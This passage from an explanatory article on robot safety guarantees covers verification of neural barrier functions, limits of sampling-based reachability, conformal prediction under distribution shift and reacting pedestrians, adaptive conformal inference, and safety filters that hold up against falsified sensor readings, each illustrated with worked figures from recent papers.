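| System | State variables | Layer sizes | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
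| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| Barrier 4 (drone avoiding an obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

This is a large improvement, and the researchers used an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card. But checking the cart and pole, which has four state variables, still took three million regions and 36 minutes, and a Franka arm has 14 state variables. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives tighter limits on the network's slope, because looser ones prevent such methods from scaling.

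The proof also applies only to the equations. In these examples, the equations leave out disturbances such as wind, so the proof does not show that the real machine has an acceptable action in every state. However, the proof covers states regardless of how often the robot visits them, including a narrow strip of unsafe states that a random test with ε = 1% can miss.

### Rare places can be far away

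The few runs that leave an envelope can also go far outside it. Suppose a robot arm slips in one run out of 200 and swings across to the far side of the table, where somebody may be sitting. An envelope that leaves out the far side still contains the arm in 99.5% of runs, so it satisfies a claim with ε = 1%.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* asks how many simulated runs it takes to find the whole reachable set, so that no part of it is further than r from the estimate, and the estimate extends no further than r beyond it. The paper proves that in the worst case, any method based on independent samples has more than a probability δ of failing if the number of runs is below

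(e^(nLT) / 2^(n+1)) × (R/r)ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ))

Here, n is the number of state variables, not the number of trials. R is the radius of a ball as large as the set of starting states, T is the length of a run, and L limits how fast neighbouring paths can separate. With LT = 1, two paths can end up 2.7 times as far apart as they started.

For an accuracy of a tenth of R and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 213 runs with two state variables and 7.3 million with six. Each additional variable multiplies the number of runs by almost 14. The zero-failure test with ε = 1% needs 299 runs in both cases because it limits only the probability of what it misses, not the distance.

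The worst case is a specially constructed system, and a particular robot may need far fewer runs. The proof also does not apply to methods that use earlier results to choose each new starting state. The researchers tested one such method, which searches for starting states that lead the arm to new places, on simulated arms with two, three and four joints. According to the trend in their results, halving the error takes about 7 times as many runs with two joints and 23 times as many with four. With independent samples, the factors are about 12 and 65. Targeted search is therefore worthwhile, although it also becomes less effective with each added joint.

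## Does the guarantee survive changed conditions and people who react?

A calibration describes the conditions during data collection. Those conditions can change on their own, as when a quiet corridor fills up at visiting time. The robot can also change them, because people respond to how it moves. Either change is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the data and those in which the robot operates.

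### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a self-driving car has to pass a pedestrian at a crossing. Engineers record 99 pedestrians while the car drives slowly and gives them plenty of room. The pedestrians walk on calmly, the predictor is rarely far off, and conformal prediction gives a safety distance C of 0.6 m. Because this distance is so small, the planner chooses a faster route that passes closer to pedestrians. They now stop short or jump back, and the predictor is often wrong by more than a metre.

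The engineers can recalibrate on recordings of the faster drive. If C comes out at 1.3 m, the car slows down and keeps farther from people, who then walk calmly again. Each calibration changes how the car drives and how people react, so the errors it was based on no longer apply.

The conformal argument fails only at the ranking step, which requires the new pedestrian's score to be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. But the 99 old scores come from slow driving and the new one comes from fast driving, so the new score could be the largest nearly every time. The 95% guarantee therefore no longer follows. Recording 9,999 pedestrians instead of 99 would not restore it, because the engineers would only measure more precisely how people behave around a slow car.

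Lindemann and colleagues excluded this problem by assuming that the robot's movements do not change how people walk. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues drop that assumption and let the car change its driving in rounds:

1. Start with a margin so wide that the first plan is safe, say 2 m.
2. Drive this plan many times and record the pedestrians.
3. Calibrate on these recordings to get a distance q, which is valid for the current plan.
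4. Work out how much the next plan could increase the pedestrians' largest errors, and add this allowance to q. The sum is the new margin.
5. Make a new plan with the new margin, and repeat.

The car does not respond to the pedestrian during a drive. It follows a fixed sequence of commands, and the plan changes only in the next round.

### How large the allowance has to be

The allowance comes from limits on how sharply one thing can change with another, known as Lipschitz assumptions. The car's next state may change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its current state or command. The pedestrian's next state may change by at most fixed multiples of any change in their own state, the car's state or the car's command, provided their intentions stay the same. Over a whole drive, these limits combine into one number, β:

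change in the pedestrian's position ≤ β × largest change in the car's commands

If a pedestrian ends up at most 30 cm from where they would otherwise have been, the prediction error grows by at most 30 cm, so an allowance of 30 cm is enough.

The calculation is still circular, because the next plan depends on the new margin and the new margin depends on how different the next plan is. A computer can search for a margin that fits. Alternatively, a further assumption gives a formula. If the planner's commands also change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the margin, multiplying that constant by β gives κ (kappa), the largest increase in the pedestrians' errors per metre of change in the margin. The new margin then has to satisfy

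new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

When q is below the old margin, the smallest solution is (q + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ). If the old margin is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25, the new margin is 1.04 m. That is q plus an allowance of 24 cm, a quarter of the 96 cm by which the margin shrank. If q is still 0.8 m after the next round, the margin falls to about 0.85 m. When q exceeds the old margin, the margin has to grow, and the matching formula works only if κ is below 1.

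Each round's recordings give confidence 1 − δ that the pedestrian stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − α in that round. The same guarantee applies to the car's safety, as long as the planner finds a route. The confidence applies to each round separately, so to have confidence 1 − δ in 20 rounds together, engineers would have to divide δ among them.

The margins do not have to settle for each round to be safe. For them to settle, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require κ to be below 1/3 and a margin to exist that exactly matches the errors it produces. With a κ of 0.25, the largest possible distance from that margin shrinks by at least a third each round, apart from calibration errors. If those errors never exceed 5 cm, the margin ends up within 20 cm of the matching one.

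### Can anyone know how strongly people react?

The theoretical β grows exponentially with the length of the drive and can be far too large to use. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' first test simulation, the car repels the pedestrian with a force that depends on the distance between them. If we apply the general formula to this pedestrian at distances of 0.8 or more, over 50 steps, we get a β of about 190. Changing the car's velocity by 1 unit would then require an allowance of 190 units of length, although the repulsion could never shift this pedestrian's position by more than 10. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too cautious and suggest estimating β from data by trying several margins and measuring how much the pedestrians' paths change. That estimate may also be wrong, and this possibility lowers the confidence in the result.

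A more basic difficulty is that people make yes-or-no decisions. Someone may cross if the car approaches at 19 km/h and wait at the kerb if it approaches at 21. This small change moves the pedestrian by several metres, and any smaller change that crosses the tipping point would do the same, so no finite β is large enough. The paper mentions a pedestrian whose decision to cross depends on how the car accelerates, which is the sort of behaviour the Lipschitz assumption has trouble with.

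### Two simulated tests

The first test used the simulated pedestrian and a predictor designed to ignore the repulsion. The target was 90% coverage, and each round had 1,000 recordings. The margin shrank from its wide starting value to about 0.78 and stayed there. The pedestrians remained inside the tube as often as required, and the car's plans improved.

Recalibrating after each round without the allowance gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the margin stopped changing. Calibrating only on pedestrians who did not react to the car gave a margin of about 0.54, and coverage fell far below 90%. The 90% claim was therefore false in both cases. A miss means that a pedestrian left the tube, not that there was a collision, and a pedestrian who backs away from a car can leave the tube without being in any danger.

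In the second test, a quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator, with a barrier-function filter around its policy. Its margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates, and its measure of progress rose from 1.6 to 2.68. There were no collisions with this method or with any of the simpler ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test therefore shows that the method can safely make a cautious robot less cautious, but not that the allowance prevents accidents.

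Two details of this test don't match the theory. The researchers used a κ of 0.6, above the limit of 1/3 for guaranteed convergence. The margins still settled, perhaps because they were shrinking and the proof has a milder condition for rounds in which the margin shrinks. The researchers also calibrated a 90% radius for each of the five quadcopters and used the largest. This covers each quadcopter with 90% probability, but the chance that at least one leaves its tube could in principle be as high as 50%. Because each round had only 200 recordings, the correction for chance made each radius much stricter than 90%, and the measured coverage stayed above the target.

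### A safety margin that makes a safe robot unsafe

A robot can invalidate its own calibration even when no people are nearby. A conformal bound on a motion model's error applies to the commands the robot sent while engineers recorded the calibration data. If a safety filter then uses the bound to change the robot's commands, the error changes too.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single state variable x that must not fall below zero. The variable starts between 0 and 1. In the engineers' model, a positive command increases x, but in reality it reduces x. The original controller always sends the command −0.3, which moves x away from zero, so every run is safe even though the model is wrong. Calibration on these runs gives a 90% bound of 1.34 on the model's error.

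The robot was safe before a barrier-function filter applied this bound, which has a 90% guarantee, as a safety margin. The filter looks for commands that would keep x above zero even if the model were off by 1.34. Its first commands, between 0.84 and 1.34 depending on x, drive x below zero in every run. The larger commands also push the model's error above 1.34 every time.

The remedy in this June 2026 paper is the same series of rounds with an allowance for each change, but applied to the model's error instead of a pedestrian's position. The system then stays inside the envelope with the chosen probability in each round after the first. The conditions on κ are the same, and β again grows exponentially with the length of a run. The starting margin no longer has to be safe, though an unsafe one would make the first round a risky way to collect data on a real robot.

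### Generating data for today's conditions

Some changes have nothing to do with the robot, such as denser traffic or fog. If engineers can measure these conditions, they can calibrate for them.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model to generate prediction errors for a given condition. While operating, the robot measures the current condition, generates 500 to 1,000 matching artificial errors and calibrates with them. It then enlarges the resulting regions to allow for differences between artificial and real errors.

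They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. Ten environments differed in how far the obstacles drifted sideways, and the measured condition was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model learned from five of the environments. A vehicle that planned its whole route in advance often violated the safety distance when the calibration data came from one fixed condition, and still did so in some runs with artificial data for the right condition. With the enlarged regions, the vehicle was safe in nearly all runs, and the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments, including the five the diffusion model had not seen. A vehicle that replanned at every step had fewer collisions under every method, even where the regions missed their target.

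The difficulty is choosing how much to enlarge the regions. Rahaman and colleagues estimate this from a few real recordings made under the same condition or, if there are none, under the most similar conditions. They would have no sound estimate for a condition unlike any recorded before. The method also does not help with a change that nobody thought to measure. Speed might be another obstacle, since generating the data and planning took up to about half a second per step, while the simulated vehicle moved in steps of an eighth of a second. The researchers leave people's reactions to the vehicle for future work.

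### Adjusting the margin after every error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no explanation of why the errors have changed. The robot makes a prediction, waits to see what happens and adjusts its miscoverage rate. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state the rule as

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − error)

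Here, α is the target rate, α(t) is the rate used at step t, and the error is 1 if the outcome fell outside its region (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). The learning rate λ (lambda) sets the size of the adjustment. α(t) falls after a miss, which makes the next region larger, and rises slightly after a hit, so the next region can be smaller. With α and λ both at 0.05, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0475 and a hit raises it by 0.0025, so 19 hits offset one miss.

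The bound on the average error over T steps is

|average error − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + λ) / (Tλ)

If α(1) is also 0.05, the right-hand side is 20/T. After 1,000 steps, the average error is within 2 percentage points of the target, so at most 7% of the regions have missed. After 100 steps, the bound is a loose 20 points, which allows up to 25% to have missed. For a robot that makes ten predictions a second, 100 steps take ten seconds, about as long as it takes to pass someone in a corridor.

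The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if somebody deliberately provokes the errors. It doesn't require exchangeability or a limit on how strongly people react. It holds because the region becomes infinite when α(t) falls below zero, and an infinite region always contains the outcome. Starting from 0.05, two misses in a row lower α(t) to −0.045, and it takes 18 steps to return to zero, so the robot has no permitted position for nearly two seconds.

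A higher learning rate makes the bound tighter. With a λ of 0.5, the average error is within 3 percentage points of the target after 100 steps. But at that rate, a single miss makes the region infinite for about 17 steps.

### Twenty errors in two seconds

An average over time doesn't show when the errors happen. Suppose a robot waits beside someone who stands still for 38 seconds. The predictor is exactly right 380 times in a row, and α(t) climbs from 0.05 to 1. By then, the region has shrunk to a single point. The person then walks off in an unexpected direction, and the next 20 predictions are wrong. Each miss lowers α(t), but the history contains so many perfect predictions that the region stays a single point for all 20 misses.

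After 400 steps, the robot has made 20 errors, an average of exactly 5%. All of them came in the two seconds when the person was moving, long enough to walk 3.2 m at 1.6 m/s. The guarantee holds, but it gave the person little protection. Engineers can limit α(t) or discard old errors, but the theorem does not require either.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, address a related weakness, which is that the rule reacts to a near miss and a catastrophe in the same way. They give each violation of the safety limit a cost between 0 and 1 and multiply the error by

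1 + w × cost

where the weight w sets how much the cost matters. With a w of 10 and a cost of 0.5, a miss counts six times. In the corridor, α(t) would fall below zero after four such misses instead of more than twenty. But a miss only counts extra if the robot has already violated its safety limit, so the first few violations still happen. In the long run, violations occur in at most a share α of the steps and the average cost is at most α/w, provided an acceptable action always exists.

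Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems, with 10,000 steps per run. On MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the new method violated the limit in 1.53% of steps and the ordinary one in 5.98%, against a target of 10%. The new method's average penalty was almost 80% lower, and its task performance was about 7% worse.

The ordinary method does even better with a stricter target, though. With a target of 1%, it violated the limit in only 0.89% of steps, and it had a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the new method at 10%. Much of the improvement on this problem could therefore come from greater caution overall rather than from paying attention to costs.

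### A filter that learns when to distrust itself

Huriot and colleagues use adaptive conformal inference for the latent safety filters described earlier, which normally compare the estimated value of each action with a fixed threshold. If conditions change, the estimates may become too optimistic while the threshold stays the same. The method, called ACoFi, adjusts the threshold in three steps:

1. After each action, the filter uses the new camera image to calculate the value again. The amount by which the earlier estimate was too high is the score.
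2. Adaptive conformal inference picks a distance q from the scores so far.
3. The policy's next action goes ahead only if its estimated value exceeds q plus a small margin and a term for the current distance to obstacles. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

They tested it on a simulated car that could move forward and steer. The car had to reach a goal five times without entering either of two obstacles. In some runs, they randomly disturbed the speed or the steering by up to 100% of its normal value. The target rate was 20%. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps in runs of about 600 steps.

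| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. ACoFi used the fallback controller more often than the fixed threshold did, about twice as often in undisturbed runs. A higher fixed threshold might therefore have achieved some of the same improvement.

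The second test is better evidence that the timing of the switches matters. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe learning, a car had to drive to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The fixed threshold reduced unsafe steps from 287 to 140 per 1,000. ACoFi reduced them to between 20 and 54, depending on the target rate, although it used the fallback controller about as often as the fixed threshold did. The car reached far fewer goals with either filter. It averaged 5.9 per run without one, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi.

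Both tests counted a step as unsafe if the learned value was too low, so the figures do not measure collisions. The guarantee likewise limits how often the filter's estimates turn out too optimistic. Huriot and colleagues call it "soft" because it does not rule out failures. The filter also scores each estimate against a later estimate from the same network. If the network makes the same error both times, as it might with an unfamiliar bag of sweets, the score is zero and the threshold does not change.

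The limit also applies to all steps together, including those when the fallback controller is in charge. In the second test, the fallback controller acted in about 42% of steps when the target was 20%. If all the permitted errors fell on the policy's own actions, they could affect about 35% of those actions.

### When the region leaves no room to plan

Infinite regions keep the average error on target, but a planner cannot use them. *CoCoNav* was designed for robots in crowds, where prediction errors change constantly. It adjusts the safety distance directly instead of through α(t). The distance grows after a miss and shrinks slightly after a hit, and a second term increases it further if misses have been too frequent for a while. Each of the 12 prediction steps has its own distance. The distance stays finite unless far more misses accumulate than the target allows.

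This weakens the theoretical bound. The possible gap between the average error and its target shrinks in proportion to 1/T for adaptive conformal inference, but only in proportion to 1/ln T for *CoCoNav*. With the formula's constant set to 1, *CoCoNav*'s average error could still be 23 points above its target after 1,000 steps, compared with the 2 points calculated above.

The planner in *CoCoNav* tries to avoid the regions but may cross them, so it always produces a route. A separate check then tests whether the route avoids them. If it doesn't, the robot tries a set of simple manoeuvres, such as waiting, slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes the check, it brakes and records that it had no certified action.

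The researchers compared methods of setting the distance in a simulated crowd of eight people walking in all directions. With adaptive conformal inference, the regions repeatedly became so large that the planner found no acceptable route. The robot reached its goal within the time limit in only 20% of runs, and took 59 seconds on average. With *CoCoNav*, it always reached its goal and took 29 seconds, but it had a collision in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for adaptive conformal inference. With ten runs per configuration, that would be two collisions against one, too few to show which method is safer.

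*CoCoNav* also ran on a real four-legged robot, but the paper gives no collision rate for it. The guarantee there would depend on how well the robot tracks people, as it limits the share of steps with too little clearance to

target + gap + share of steps with a lost pedestrian or no certified action

Nobody knows the last term until the robot has moved through the crowd. If the robot loses track of someone or has no certified action in 15% of steps, a 10% target becomes a limit of at least 25%.

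## What do false sensor readings do to an envelope?

A separate envelope protects the robot from the policy's mistakes, but the envelope and the policy often rely on the same cameras and position estimate. If a camera error hides an obstacle, the policy may propose a move through it, and the envelope will accept the move.

Suppose the braking robot is 1 m from the wall, but its position estimate puts it 1.4 m away. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the filter applies the correct braking formula to the wrong distance and allows about 2.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s. If the robot starts braking there at 2.4 m/s, it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

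### Noise, delay, missing objects and interference

Random noise scatters readings around the true value, and averaging reduces the error. If a distance reading is typically off by 5 cm, the average of 25 independent readings is typically off by 1 cm. But at 30 readings a second, those 25 readings are 0.4 s old on average, so a robot approaching a wall at 1 m/s would overestimate the distance by 40 cm. Engineers can correct for the robot's motion, but correcting for a person's motion requires a prediction.

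Sensor delay also reduces the margin. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.2 m during a 0.2 s delay. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.32 m, so the real gap is 0.52 m smaller than the measured one. Engineers can add a known delay to the reaction time in the separation formula. If the delay varies, they have to add the longest one.

An object that the detector misses is harder to allow for. Calibrating the detector, as in the rooms full of chairs, enlarges the boxes it draws, but when it misses a person, there may be no box near them to enlarge.

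Someone can also falsify readings on purpose. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) mentions the hijacking of an RQ-170 drone, in which GPS manipulation is suspected.

### Why ordinary calibration does not cover an attack

Suppose conformal calibration on ordinary images bounds the error of a camera-based position estimate at 10 cm with 95% probability. Suppose also that a certain pattern of light makes the estimate wrong by a metre, but occurs in only one image in ten thousand, so it has almost no effect on the calibration. Someone who knows the pattern could produce it in every image, and the error would then exceed 10 cm every time.

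An attacked image is no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that changes too small for a person to notice can drastically reduce coverage. Adaptive conformal inference allows for deliberate errors, but the robot has to find out after each step whether the true value fell outside its region, and it may never notice a miss if it checks with the same false readings.

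Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the image. If ordinary errors are at most 10 cm with 95% probability, and no permitted change can shift the estimate by more than 30 cm, a margin of 40 cm covers both with 95% probability. The robot must keep this larger margin even when nobody is attacking it. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, speed up the calculation with networks whose output can change only a limited amount for a given change in the image. They also found a mathematical mistake in an earlier guarantee of coverage under attack, which a later paper had repeated.

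Engineers can also calibrate on images they have attacked themselves. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that coverage then stays close to its target for a range of attack strengths, but a strong enough attack still pushes it lower. The engineers therefore have to guess how strong an attack will be. The experiments in these three papers used image classifiers, not robots.

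### A stress test of humanoid filters

SPARK is a set of simulated tasks for comparing humanoid safety filters. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (May 2026), Ghosh, Sow and Zhang used one of these tasks, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid has to reach a goal among fixed obstacles. They first made the scene more crowded. The table gives the number of time steps in collision and the average distance between the arm and its goal, presumably in metres.

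| Filter | Collision steps, 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles | Goal distance, 5 obstacles | Goal distance, 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| Potential field (PFM) | 0 | 258 | 646 | 0.062 | 0.143 |
| Sliding mode (SMA) | 0 | 168 | 96 | 0.048 | 0.068 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Safe set algorithm (SSA) | 166 | 314 | 294 | 0.047 | 0.074 |

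Crowding gives the filter more conditions to satisfy at once, though it does not falsify any readings. With 30 obstacles, the robot collided under every filter, and the arm stayed 42% to 131% farther from its goal than with five. Three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, so the positions of the obstacles probably matter a great deal. One long contact can also account for a hundred collision steps.

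Ghosh and colleagues then tested random errors in the measured distances, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, and delays of up to ten simulation steps, in runs of 2,000 steps. The potential-field filter pushes the robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it. With low or medium noise, it had many more collision steps and kept the arm much farther from its goal. The barrier-function and SSS filters changed little, and the sliding-mode filter became moderately less safe. With delays, the potential-field filter instead had the fewest collision steps, while SSA had the most at the longest delay.

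This suggests that a filter's performance with clean readings is a poor guide to its performance with false ones. The results are weak evidence about which filter is best, because they come from one task and few runs, some of which took several hours. Some runs also produced repeated reports that the filter had found no solution, but Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, showed that attackers can exploit humanoid safety filters to cause collisions.

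### Adding the position error to the barrier condition

If engineers know how wrong the state estimate can be, they can design the filter to allow for that error. Suppose the filter limits a slow robot's speed towards a wall to 1 m/s for each metre of distance. At an estimated distance of 1 m, the limit is 1 m/s. If the estimate could be off by 0.4 m, the wall could be only 0.6 m away, so the limit falls to 0.6 m/s.

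Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this. Their filter requires the usual barrier condition to hold with an extra margin of

largest estimation error × (A + B × size of the command)

A and B limit how sharply the terms of the condition change with the state. The margin grows with the command because an error in the state estimate also makes the command's effect uncertain. The proof assumes that each sensor reading can come from only one state, so it doesn't cover an obstacle hidden behind a cupboard.

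In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway that had to stop before a line 2 m away. It moved at up to 1 m/s and estimated its position with a camera. The researchers set the largest error at 0.4 m after comparing the estimates with more accurate measurements. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the real Segway crossed it. The extra margin kept both behind the line.

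A fixed margin makes the robot too cautious wherever its estimate is good. The method in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) can be used without knowing the size of the error in advance. But if the chosen margin is too small for the error, the proof guarantees only that the robot stays inside an enlarged envelope, which may include unsafe states. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this enlargement by adjusting the margin at every step.

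In one test, a tracked robot had to avoid two obstacles on a raised platform. Without a margin, the robot fell off the platform after 24 seconds. A fixed margin kept it safe but took it farther from its planned path. The adjustable margin also kept it safe, and calculating it took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. A third margin, which depended only on how close the robot was to the border, had been safe in simulation but broke the safety limit on the real robot. The adjustable margin relied on a 95% confidence range from the robot's position estimator, so it may be too small when that range is wrong.

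### GUARDIAN: safe for every state the image allows

These filters need a limit on the error in the estimated state, but an attacker changes the image, and a tiny change in the image can cause a large error in the state. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate that error while the robot is moving. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It takes the camera image, which somebody may have altered, and assumes that no pixel is off by more than a chosen limit.
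2. It calculates bounds on the position estimates that the network could produce for any image within that limit. The calculation encloses the network between linear functions, like the method for checking neural barrier functions.
3. It widens these bounds by the largest error the network makes on unaltered images. The result is a box that contains the true state.
4. It accepts the policy's action u only if the next state would be safe from every state in the box, whatever the disturbance.
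5. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case over the whole box.

The fourth step uses the value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with x′ for the next state and w for the disturbance as before:

min over x in the box and over w of V(x′) ≥ 0

The guarantee holds even when no action passes this test, as long as one direction of control is safe for every possible state near the border. If an aircraft may be on or just beyond the left edge of a runway, steering right helps wherever it is. The true state started inside the envelope, so this command keeps it there. But if the box stretches from one edge of the runway to the other, steering right could be the wrong choice, and the proof no longer applies. The filter can check this only while the robot is running, because the size of the box depends on the image. The proof also covers only one control input at a time.

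### GUARDIAN in simulation

In the main test, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network estimated its position from simulated images of 8 × 16 pixels. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, drove the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but it stayed on the runway with the GUARDIAN filter. For about 3 m of the journey, the box of possible states extended past the edge, and the filter steered as far to the right as it could.

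Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the altered images, and all of them stayed on the runway. These paths covered many possible true positions but only one attack. Each filter step took 0.032 s, less than the 0.1 s between the aircraft's commands.

In a second test, a vehicle in a 10 m square estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An attacker could falsify each distance by up to 0.05. Some runs left the square with an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter, but all 20 runs stayed inside with GUARDIAN for each of two landmark arrangements. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the same attack caused larger position errors in some places, and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle farther from the border there. Each step took only 0.0042 s because this estimator was smaller.

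The last test compared GUARDIAN with the three barrier-function methods at keeping a single number between −1 and 1. The sensor formula implies that the same disturbance can shift the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. GUARDIAN was cautious near the lower limit and let the number come close to the upper one. Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter was equally cautious at both. Dean and colleagues' filter used the same bounds as GUARDIAN but stayed farther from the limits, and Daş and colleagues' filter let the number fall below the lower limit. When the disturbance was doubled, Dean and colleagues' filter could no longer find an acceptable action, while GUARDIAN stayed safe. Rober and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods were not designed for attacks.

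GUARDIAN is the most complete of these defences, but it is far from ready to protect a humanoid. It was tested only in simulation, and its value function needs a grid, which limits it to a few state variables. A 640 × 480 camera image has 2,400 times as many pixels as the runway images, which had 128. The bounds on a larger network may take too long to calculate or be too loose to leave any acceptable action. The filter also offers no guarantee if an attacker changes the image by more than the assumed limit, for example by covering the lens.

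### Finding out which sensor is wrong

A robot with several sensors can compare their readings. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a wall as 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 m. Noise can shift each reading by up to 0.1 m, and at most one reading is false. The first two readings agree, and neither agrees with 5.0 m, so the robot can discard that reading. If it had only the readings 2.0 and 5.0 m, either could be false, and the robot would have to be safe with the wall at either distance.

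Tan and colleagues' secure safety filter for drones assumes that an attacker controls at most a set number of sensors, without assuming which ones. For every combination of sensors that could be uncompromised, the filter looks for a state that fits their recent readings and the drone's commands. It drops a combination if the readings contradict each other by more than noise can explain. The next command must then satisfy the barrier condition for every remaining state, with an allowance for noise.

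The drone had eight measurements, two of its position and two of its velocity in each horizontal direction, and the secure filter could handle one false measurement. Tan and colleagues falsified a position reading in four ways: they fixed it at a constant, added noise, scaled it or shifted it. On a real quadrotor that had to stay inside a 6 m square, the ordinary filter let it leave the square in three of the four cases. After the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there in all four.

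The theorem assumes that an acceptable command always exists, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify. When their filter found none, it sent the drone a command to stop moving. Stopping is reasonable inside an empty square but might not be when something is flying towards the drone.

### Independent sensors and hardware limits

The real quadrotor carried two sets of sensors, but Tan and colleagues used only one in the test. They copied its position estimate and falsified the copy. The test showed that the filter can reject a false copy, but not that two real sensors would agree closely enough when neither is under attack. It also did not cover a fault that affects both sensors.

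Such shared faults limit how much a second sensor helps. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss a person one time in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the person one time in a million. But if fog blinds both one time in ten thousand, both miss the person at least a hundred times as often. Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together, and giving each sensor its own computer and power supply removes other shared causes of failure.

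Limits in the hardware still work when every camera is wrong. Capping the current to an arm's motors limits their torque without relying on data about where people are. A speed cap reduces both the distance the arm travels during a delay and the force of a collision. At 0.25 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the arm moves 5 cm instead of 20 cm during a 0.2 s delay, and it has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy. But a slow arm holding a knife can still cut someone. A torque cap can also make a humanoid less safe if it leaves the legs too weak to stop a fall.

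## How much safety does a stated probability buy?

A robot that is "99% safe" could leave its envelope hundreds of times an hour or once in a hundred shifts, depending on what the 99% refers to. The table converts a 1% violation probability into violations per hour of continuous work.

| What the 1% applies to | Pace of work | Expected violations an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 15 a second | 540 |
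| Each two-second prediction | One after another | 18 |
| Each task | 30 seconds a task | 1.2 |
| Each encounter with a person | 20 an hour | 0.2 |
| Each eight-hour shift | Continuous | 0.00125 |
| Share of a region's volume | Any | Unknown |

Engineers can multiply a stated probability by the number of actions, tasks or encounters in an hour to get the expected number of violations per hour. This works even if violations tend to come in groups. The chance of an hour without violations is harder to work out because it depends on that grouping. If the tasks are independent, a robot with a 1% risk per 30-second task has about a 70% chance of at least one violation in an hour. If most violations happen with a few unusual people, more hours pass without a violation, but the hours that do have violations tend to have several.

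A share of volume, such as the one X-Safe limits, can't be converted to an hourly rate in the same way, because the rate depends on where in the region the policy moves the arm.

Stating the probability per hour instead of per task doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. If each task takes 30 seconds, one violation per 1,000 hours is one per 120,000 tasks. To give a finite region at that level, conformal prediction needs about 120,000 calibration tasks, or about 1,000 hours of recordings.

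### From a violation to an injury

A violation need not hurt anybody. If the envelope requires a clearance of 50 cm, a person who stands 45 cm from the robot counts as a violation but is unharmed. For injuries from contact, the rate is

violations per hour × share that lead to contact × share of contacts that injure

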